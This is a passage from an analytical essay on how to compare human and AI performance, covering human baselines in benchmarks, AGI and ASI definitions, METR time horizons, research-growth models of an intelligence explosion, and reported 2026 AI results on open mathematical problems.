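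The 2023 survey used the same definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents together gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2047. The definition requires the machines to be unaided, but it doesn't specify which tools the workers have or what year they work in. A respondent who answers 2047 might be picturing the workers of 2023, or workers who have used AI for their whole careers and would be much harder to beat. Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which leaves open whether scientists get better at their work.

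Other forecasting questions have the same gap. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than "humans" at every cognitive task. *Year of machine intelligence outperforming humans*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, refers to "human workers" and had an estimate of April 2028. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey, one version of which set the threshold at "the median human paid to do that task in 2019" for more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This wording specifies the people and the date, which implies the tools they would have.

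Choosing the right person to compare machines with is hard. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that set its threshold at "a typical human" in most professions. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that people differ too much in education and access to tools for "human-level" to define anything. This is a good objection to using the phrase alone, but a forecaster can answer it by specifying the person's education and tools.

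Benchmarks hold people constant more literally, because researchers test a group of people once and then compare model after model with the same score. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that a problem conventionally counts as solved when the best system working alone beats that score. Often nobody can tell how demanding the score was. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested.

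METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, but know as little about the project as a new employee would. An eight-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do everything an established employee does in a day.

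The choice of person makes a large difference to the estimated time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that an error as large as the typical spread between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects every task equally does not alter the growth rate. The doubling time could change if METR gave the harder tasks to more able people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

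Cost discourages researchers from repeating such baselines. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

In growth models, the idea production function requires an assumption about how fast human research effort will grow. The simplest is that the past trend of about 4% more researchers a year will continue. But a researcher with a better AI model can do more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8,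 which on this task is equivalent to 80% more working time from the same people.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes such gains as a loop in which better AI adds research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. The extra labour may stop helping if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. In a model like this, a forecaster can reasonably keep the number of human researchers on its old trend, because the AI's contribution appears separately. But it is a mistake to use that trend outside the model as the human benchmark for machines, since real researchers also have the AI.

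AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's help probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

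### A threshold that moves

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest account of the problem. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. Because both definitions are relative to human performance, the thresholds rise as better technology and education make people more capable.

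Taken to the limit, this would make superintelligence impossible by definition. However good a machine was, people could in principle build one just as good and use it to do the same task, so the machine would not exceed them. Genewein and colleagues consider this result clearly against the spirit of the term.

Genewein and colleagues solve this by holding constant the technology that people may use. For ASI, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. This group is about as large as a whole specialised research field or a large company. A superintelligence would reliably outperform it in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The researchers think ten years would be too short for the experts to build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem. The actual field of AI had only reached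 GPT-3, an early large language model, by 2020, which supports their view.

Nobody can run this test, because experts can't forget everything they have learned since 2010. But we can use the historical record instead. If a large field worked on a problem from 2010 to 2020 and failed to solve it, even with the technology developed during that decade, it probably would have failed with only 2010 technology. A machine that solves the problem has then beaten something close to the imagined group. The match is imperfect because real fields are less well coordinated and rarely put all their people on one problem.

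The threshold for AGI is less precise. Genewein and colleagues place it at the median performance of "today's humans". Many people already use chatbots, and the definition does not specify whether the median human may use one. "Today" will also mean something different to a reader in 2030.

They also considered defining ASI as "human obsolescence", which a machine would reach once it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They rejected this partly because the standard might be much higher, if people can keep improving the results of AI systems that already far exceed them. They also thought it would encourage the mistaken idea that people had become superfluous, when someone would still have to use the machine to produce things that people find worthwhile. These are reasonable objections to the name and to how high the standard is. But the definition has a practical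 advantage over the one they chose, because researchers can give the same problem to a machine alone and to a machine with people, and see whether the people help.

### Sampling people and choosing their tools

In another Google DeepMind proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest testing AI systems on ten abilities, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States.

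The resulting profile shows what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each ability. A system above the median on all ten abilities matches at least half of the people tested, and one in the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost any of them.

A sample of educated adults is a good baseline for claims about people in general, but a poor one for claims about research. Researchers make up only about 0.15% of the world's population, so a sample of 1,000 educated adults would probably contain just a few. A machine in the 99th percentile of that sample could still be worse than every specialist in a field. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. The sample's average could also fall as more people finish school and meet the education requirement, which would shift the baseline.

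Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the AI system. They acknowledge that tools can spoil a test. For example, a test of historical knowledge that allows web searches measures search skill rather than memory.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that testing a tool-using model without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. People should likewise be tested with the tools they normally use, which he thinks account for most of what is distinctive about human thinking.

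People given the same tools as the AI may lack the ones they normally use. A mathematician might get a code interpreter she has never used, but lose her colleagues and her library. If people may instead use whatever they normally use, many will use a language model. The comparison is then between a machine alone and a machine with a person, as in the "human obsolescence" definition.

Adding a person does not always help. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which people working with AI assessed systematic reviews of research with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than people or AI alone. But they cite another finding that an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

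### How much human improvement delays the machine

Suppose a machine scores one-eighth as high as people on some measure of performance, and its score doubles every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this doubling time for time horizons. If people do not improve, the machine needs three doublings to catch up, which take 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 months.

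If people improve too, the gap closes more slowly. When the machine doubles every *m* months and people double every *h* months, the machine gains 1/*m* − 1/*h* doublings on them each month. The number of months until it catches up is

*t* = log₂(gap) / (1/*m* − 1/*h*).

For example, people who improve by 10% a year take about 87 months to double, so *t* = 3 / (1/3.6 − 1/87), or about 11.3 months.

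| How fast people improve | Months until the machine catches up | People's performance by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.8 | the same |
| 10% a year | 11.3 | 1.09 times |
| Doubling every year | 15.4 | 2.4 times |
| Doubling every 6 months | 27 | 23 times |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | never | – |

If humans improve by 10% a year, the machine catches up only about two weeks later. A forecaster can safely ignore that delay, especially since the choice of person matters much more. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found is 1.2 doublings, which would move the catch-up date by about 4.3 months in either direction.

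People who work with AI may improve much faster than 10% a year. The participants in METR's pilot were 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, although the two models came out less than a year apart. One pilot on one programming task cannot give a rate for research in general, but the result is much closer to doubling every year than to 10% a year. If people did improve that fast, a forecaster who assumed no improvement would predict a date for the machine catching up that was more than four months too early.

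The last row applies to people who use the same AI they are competing with. As long as they can get everything the machine offers and add something of their own, they stay ahead however fast it improves. The formula then gives no date for the machine to catch up, and the important quantity is how much the people add.

### A fixed or a moving baseline

The human baseline for tracking a machine's progress should stay fixed. A machine whose capability doubles every 3.6 months becomes about ten times as capable in a year. If people using the same AI also become ten times as capable, comparing the two will show no progress. A fixed baseline also makes it possible to settle whether a forecast came true, because the threshold doesn't change after the prediction.

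However, a fixed baseline is hard to extend to new tests. By 2030 it may be difficult to find programmers who are used to working without AI. People tested without AI are not equivalent to people in 2019, because they may have lost skills since then, as the doctors at the Polish clinics may have. Researchers who want a fixed baseline therefore need to test people before their tools change. They also need to keep the questions private so that later models cannot learn the answers in training.

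Decisions usually call for a moving baseline, because they depend on what people can do now. A hospital deciding whether to let a machine read scans alone needs to know whether it does better than the hospital's current doctors using their current software, and a comparison with the doctors of 2019 is little help.

Kulveit and colleagues want evaluators to focus on teams of people and AI. They point out that tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, already in effect test a team. They also cite evidence that making an AI system more accurate on its own can make the team less effective, because people find it harder to predict what the system will do. They would still test AI alone for quick screening and when evaluating systems such as driverless cars.

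A moving baseline makes changes in a machine's lead over people hard to interpret. If the lead shrinks, the machine may have got worse or the people may have improved. An evaluator can find out which by also comparing the machine with a fixed baseline.

### What a comparison should state

A claim that a machine matches people should state which people, with which tools, at what date and with how much time. The definitions and tests above vary widely in how much of this they specify:

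| Baseline | People | Tools | Date | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | "Human workers" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Median person paid to do the task | Not stated | 2019 | Not stated |
| Burnell and colleagues | Representative adults with upper secondary education | Same as the AI's | When tested | Not stated |
| METR's time horizons | Professionals with about five years' experience | Generally the same as the AI's | When tested | As fast as they can |
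| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | Median human | Not stated | "Today" | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Technology of 2010 | 2010 | Ten years |

Time limits can change the result of a comparison but are easy to overlook. A machine might beat people who have ten minutes and lose to the same people when they have a week. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to describe the testing conditions for people and any differences from the AI's test. It also asks how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. Developers without a human baseline should explain why.

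A complete claim might be, "In March 2026, a model solved more of a set of programming tasks than the median of 40 software engineers with five years' experience. Each engineer had eight hours and a web browser, but no language model."

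## Comparing growth rates of human and machine research

A fixed baseline shows whether a machine has caught up with people, but what happens next depends on how fast human and machine research each grow. Many comparisons mistakenly measure growth in machines' inputs or test scores against growth in the results of human research. For example, the computing power behind AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, while technology in the US economy improves by less than 2% a year. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, so judging people by their inputs too would suggest that human progress had sped up enormously, even though the growth of technology has slowed.

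### Effective compute

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer doubles its chips and also finds a method that needs half as much computation, its effective compute quadruples. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly trends:

- A dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power.
- Developers spend 2.5 times as much on hardware.
- Better algorithms reach the same performance with a third of the computation.

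Together these give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold growth a year. The threefold figure for algorithms is especially uncertain. They also cite an estimate of sixfold, which would make the total 22.5.

Only the first two trends are inputs in the sense that economists use for human research. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by wages to find how many researchers it could hire. The equivalent for machines is the computing power that spending buys, which grows 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75-fold a year. Effective compute also counts better algorithms, which are a result of research, so it mixes inputs with results. Economists don't multiply the number of human researchers by the quality of their methods.

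Growth in compute also doesn't show how fast ability grows. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential too.

### Capability scores and time horizons

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch's data that the index rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. If better algorithms count the same as more computing power, 11-fold annual growth in effective compute adds about 16 points a year. The index therefore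 rises linearly when inputs grow exponentially. Its scale is arbitrary, so twice the score does not mean twice the ability.

METR's time horizon has a more meaningful unit, the working time of skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and fitted a curve for each model, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 64-hour tasks has a time horizon of eight hours, though the model itself may need only minutes to complete an eight-hour task.

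Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

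Estimates for the best models are imprecise. Early in 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for those. METR also averages only the times of people who succeeded, which makes a task look easier than it is if many others gave up. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

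The measure also works best for tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason may be that developers can train a model on millions of programming or mathematics problems whose answers are checked automatically, but cannot automatically check whether a research direction is good.

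This table puts the measures side by side, using recent growth rates except in the last row:

| Measure | What it tracks | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers worldwide | Human input | 4.4% |
| Computing power for AI | Machine input | 3.75-fold |
| Effective compute | Machine input and better algorithms | About 11-fold |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Machine ability | About 16 points |
| Time horizon | Machine ability | About tenfold |
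| Technology in the US economy, average since the 1930s | Results of research | Just over 1.5% |

None of the machine measures counts discoveries. A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean ten times as many results, because a project can depend on a task the model still fails. Suppose a project has twenty tasks, nineteen of which take a person less than a week and one of which takes three months. A model with a time horizon of one week can do most of the tasks, but the project still has to wait for a person to do the three-month one.

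### When machine effort overtakes human effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, avoid the main error by comparing effort with effort. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much, working remotely. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. Effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year. If developers use the whole gain to make existing models cheaper to run, the same chips can run about ten times as many copies each year.
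3. The computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold a year. Together, these allow 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many AI researchers of the same ability each year.
4. While AI contributes little, total research effort grows slowly. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI research effort.

The table shows how sudden the change would be, with human effort set at 100 in the year when the two are equal:

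| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 92 | 0.2 | 93 | – |
| One year before | 96 | 4 | 100 | 8% |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 200 | Doubled |
| One year after | 104 | 2,500 | 2,604 | 13-fold |

A year before the two are equal, an observer would see AI doing only 4% of the research and might easily dismiss it.

The second step is the weakest. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with falling prices for running models, but they also argue on theoretical grounds, in a footnote, that halving the cost of running a model takes four times as much effective training compute. In that case, tenfold growth in training compute would cut the cost only to about a third, and AI research effort would grow about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. On the other hand, they leave out the gains from making AI researchers more able instead of more numerous.

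They also say that AI research effort grows 600 times faster than human effort, because 25-fold growth in a year is an increase of 2,400%, while human effort grows 4%. This ratio depends on the period chosen, and the same trends measured over a month give a ratio of about 94. Comparing doubling times avoids this problem. Human effort doubles in about 17.7 years and AI effort in 2.6 months, which is about 82 times as fast.

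### A century of progress in a decade

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI catches up with people just as training runs stop getting larger. Better algorithms still multiply AI research effort by 2.5 each year, and computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year. After ten years it is about ten million times as large.

They put this into the idea production function, in which the growth rate of technology *A* is proportional to *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*), where *S* is research effort. They set *λ* to 0.75 and *β* to 2.4. If human effort grows by 4% a year, technology then grows steadily by 0.75 / 2.4 × 4% = 1.25% a year. We can calculate what happens in the decade after AI catches up:

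1. Set *A* and *S* to 1 at the start. After *t* years of fivefold growth, *S* is 5^*t*.
2. Adding up *S*^0.75 over the ten years gives about 144,700. If effort had stayed at 1, the sum would be 10.
3. The formula makes *A*^*β* rise in proportion to this sum, so *A*^2.4 reaches 1 + 2.4 × 0.0125 × 144,700, or about 4,340.
4. *A* is therefore 4,340^(1/2.4), or about 33.

Technology improves 33-fold, which would take about 280 years at 1.25% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse report about 50-fold, or more than 300 years, from a numerical calculation. Both are well above the 3.5-fold improvement of a century of progress. With steady growth, achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 2.2-fold a year, slightly more than the yearly doubling MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate.

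### Harder ideas and slow experiments

The result is sensitive to *β*, the exponent for rising difficulty. The table shows the calculation repeated with larger values of *β*, keeping *λ* at 0.75 and technology's starting growth rate at 1.25%.

| *β* | Technology after ten years | Years of progress at 1.25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 33 times as advanced | 280 |
| 3.4 | 13 times | 205 |
| 4.8 | 6.6 times | 151 |
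| 7.2 | 3.7 times | 105 |

The last value is as high as the one for corn seed, and the decade still produces about a century of progress. However, a larger *β* would also slow human research. With effort growing by 4% a year, people would need about 280 years to reach the same technology whatever the value of *β*, because for any given *β* technology in this formula depends only on the accumulated total of *S*^*λ*. The value of *λ* matters more. At 0.4, the value implied by Chu and Evans's figures for crowded fields, the decade would be worth about 175 years of human research.

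Experiments that nobody can speed up are a more serious obstacle. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four of which are trials in patients. Even if AI did everything else instantly, development would still take four years, so it would be only 2.5 times as fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse test a version of the formula in which technology's growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because extra researchers eventually have little to do except wait for results. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes technology grow about 13 times as fast. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this assumption. Growth also reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. It averages about seven times as fast over the ten years, which gives about 70 years of progress. This version also leaves out the rising difficulty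 of finding new ideas, which would lower the figure further.

They give two main reasons to expect a century of progress anyway. The first is that fields such as mathematics and computer science, which need few physical experiments, could advance fast enough to raise the average. But they measure a century of progress by productivity in the whole economy, and a theorem adds nothing to productivity until someone finds a use for it. The second, stronger reason is that with so much labour available, AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results.

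### Whether AI research can accelerate itself

Part of the growth in AI research effort so far has come from buying more chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider whether progress could accelerate without more chips once AI does all AI research.

Machines can run out of easy improvements too. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which nobody can improve more than twofold. But AI research also has a feedback that most research lacks, since better software provides more researchers. If *A* is now the efficiency of AI software, doubling it allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort *S* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to

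*A*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*) = *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

Researchers call the ratio *r* = *λ* / *β* the returns to research effort. When *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Progress continues at a constant rate when *r* equals 1 and slows down when *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software cannot improve beyond physical limits.

Falling research productivity does not rule out acceleration. For chips, Bloom and colleagues' figures (*λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.2) give an *r* of 5, even though research productivity fell 18-fold. Chip progress did not accelerate by itself because designing chips still required people, so companies had to keep hiring. For the US economy as a whole, *r* is only about 0.3.

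Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated *r* from past progress in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of them include values below 1.

Averaging the central estimates gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then raises its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, provided that *r* stayed the same and nothing else held research back.

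These estimates of *r* could be too high or too low:

- **Too high.** Computing power grew quickly during the years studied, and some better algorithms work well only in very large models. With fixed computing power, the same research might have achieved less.
- **Too low.** Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also assume that a more able AI researcher is worth only as much as a proportional number of extra copies, when no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a brilliant one.
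- **Either.** Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each area, which may be growing faster or slower than the real workforce.

The need for experiments could also slow AI research, because testing a new training method takes computing power. Chan and colleagues note that if the tests must grow along with the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Researchers may be able to avoid this by learning from small tests, but nobody knows how reliably these predict results in the largest models. Training runs that last three months or more also limit the pace of research, although developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

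Cunningham and colleagues use a different test for the period before AI does all the research. They take *r* to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also tripled. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the Epoch index by 0.065 points. Progress can keep accelerating without other help only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per full point.

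Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been at most about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive after its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, which works out to about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Staff probably overestimate the benefit, so 9% is probably too high, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing.

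Chan and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because they assume full automation. Under full automation, a 1% gain in efficiency provides 1% more researchers. While people still do part of the work, the same gain adds less than that.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, which concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to do the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

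When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The earlier Anthropic models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure based on judgment rather than measurement. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR says much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations.

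Activity has grown much more than progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If the company's models are improving only twice as fast, either much of the extra code adds little or something other than writing code limits progress.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same report. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's public report that Anthropic has already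 crossed that threshold.

Davidson sees the doubling as evidence against some economists' prediction that a shortage of computing power would stop extra research labour from helping. He adds that the shortage could still appear later, and that finding some algorithms may require larger training runs.

AI could ease such a shortage by choosing experiments well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic assessment comparing its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic was judging its own models, but the result gives some support to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about better experiments, at least where experiments are digital. Better decisions do not shorten a clinical trial, because researchers still have to wait for patients to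 respond.

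## Comparing humans and machines on one list of open problems

Mathematics allows the cleanest comparison between people and machines. Mathematicians do not have to wait for patients to respond to a treatment, and they often publish a problem decades before anyone solves it. A proof is either right or wrong, and many of the problems are older than computers, so nobody chose them to favour AI.

A computer can also check whether a proof is correct, usually with a language called Lean. Someone translates the problem into Lean, then writes the proof in steps small enough for the program to confirm that each one follows from earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. Its weak point is the translation, because if that misstates the problem, Lean will still accept a correct proof of the misstated version.

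### How long people take

A conjecture is a statement proposed as true but not yet proved or disproved. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) estimates how long conjectures stay open. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020.

Averaging only the resolved conjectures would underestimate how long conjectures stay open, because it would leave out those still unresolved. The group therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method common in medical statistics. For each age, it calculates what share of the conjectures still open at that age stay open a little longer. If 50 conjectures are open after 80 years and people resolve one of them in the next year, that share is 98%. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the estimated chance that a conjecture stays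 open that long.

The results fit a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of all notable conjectures are still open a century after they were proposed. An open conjecture has about a 0.7% chance of being solved each year, however old it is. Conjectures that stay open longer tend to be harder, but there are also far more mathematicians than there were a century ago, and these two effects may roughly cancel. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the half-life. For example, people tend to forget conjectures that were solved within weeks, which makes the half-life look longer.

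### The last six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) compares this human pace with the recent one. It ranks open problems by how often they are mentioned in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature. By 2 December 2026, AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, had resolved 32 of the top 100 problems within six months. That is more than people resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any previous year was four, in both 1984 and 2008.

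Thirty-two problems in six months is a rate of 64 a year. From 1992 to 2025, people resolved at most 31 problems, or about 0.9 a year, so the pace has risen at least seventyfold. From 1975 to 2025, they resolved 54, or about 1.1 a year, which makes the increase about sixtyfold.

The table gives Binder's figures by rank. The yearly rates are the share of problems at each rank that people or machines resolved per year.

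| Rank | Resolved 1975–2025 | Yearly rate | Resolved since May 2026 | Yearly rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% | 47 times |

The human rates are a little higher than the AI Impacts rate, but of the same order of magnitude. The speed-up is large at every rank, so AI has not solved only obscure problems. The differences between ranks mean little, since the first two rows contain only nine recent solutions. Binder suggests that the high figure for the top ten could be due to luck or to the extra effort developers put into famous problems.

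Among the top 300 problems, explicit counterexamples (single cases that show a general statement to be false) made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up about a third for both. This larger sample does not support what some mathematicians suspected over the summer, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. A machine can find these by trying many cases, without understanding much about why the statement fails.

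### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

AI's first successes came on problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten, but the solutions were already in the literature. On 4 January 2026 two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a problem for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

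The problems soon became more important. On 20 May, OpenAI's counterexample disproved Erdős's well-known unit distance conjecture from 1946, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July, a Claude model and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) dates to 1939. In September, OpenAI set thousands of AI agents to work on whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, as Conover (2026) reported in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

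On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are impractical to compute. Another paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that this paper limits the error in the usual estimate of how many primes lie below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), which is 10^14 for *x* = 10^16. The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly *x*^(1/2), or 10^8.

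On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true together, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Many proofs that certain problems are hard to compute assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

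Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that on 20 November Alpöge posted four pages announcing a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, together with 17 million lines of Lean code. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day. A 25 November version has 76,000 lines. Computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions.

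The change was sudden. In mid-August, the evaluators at METR published *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which looked at well-known lists of problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. One was Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, of which people had resolved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. Across all the lists, METR found only three problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026, one of them only in part, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. Most of what Binder found came after that count.

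### Failures and mistakes

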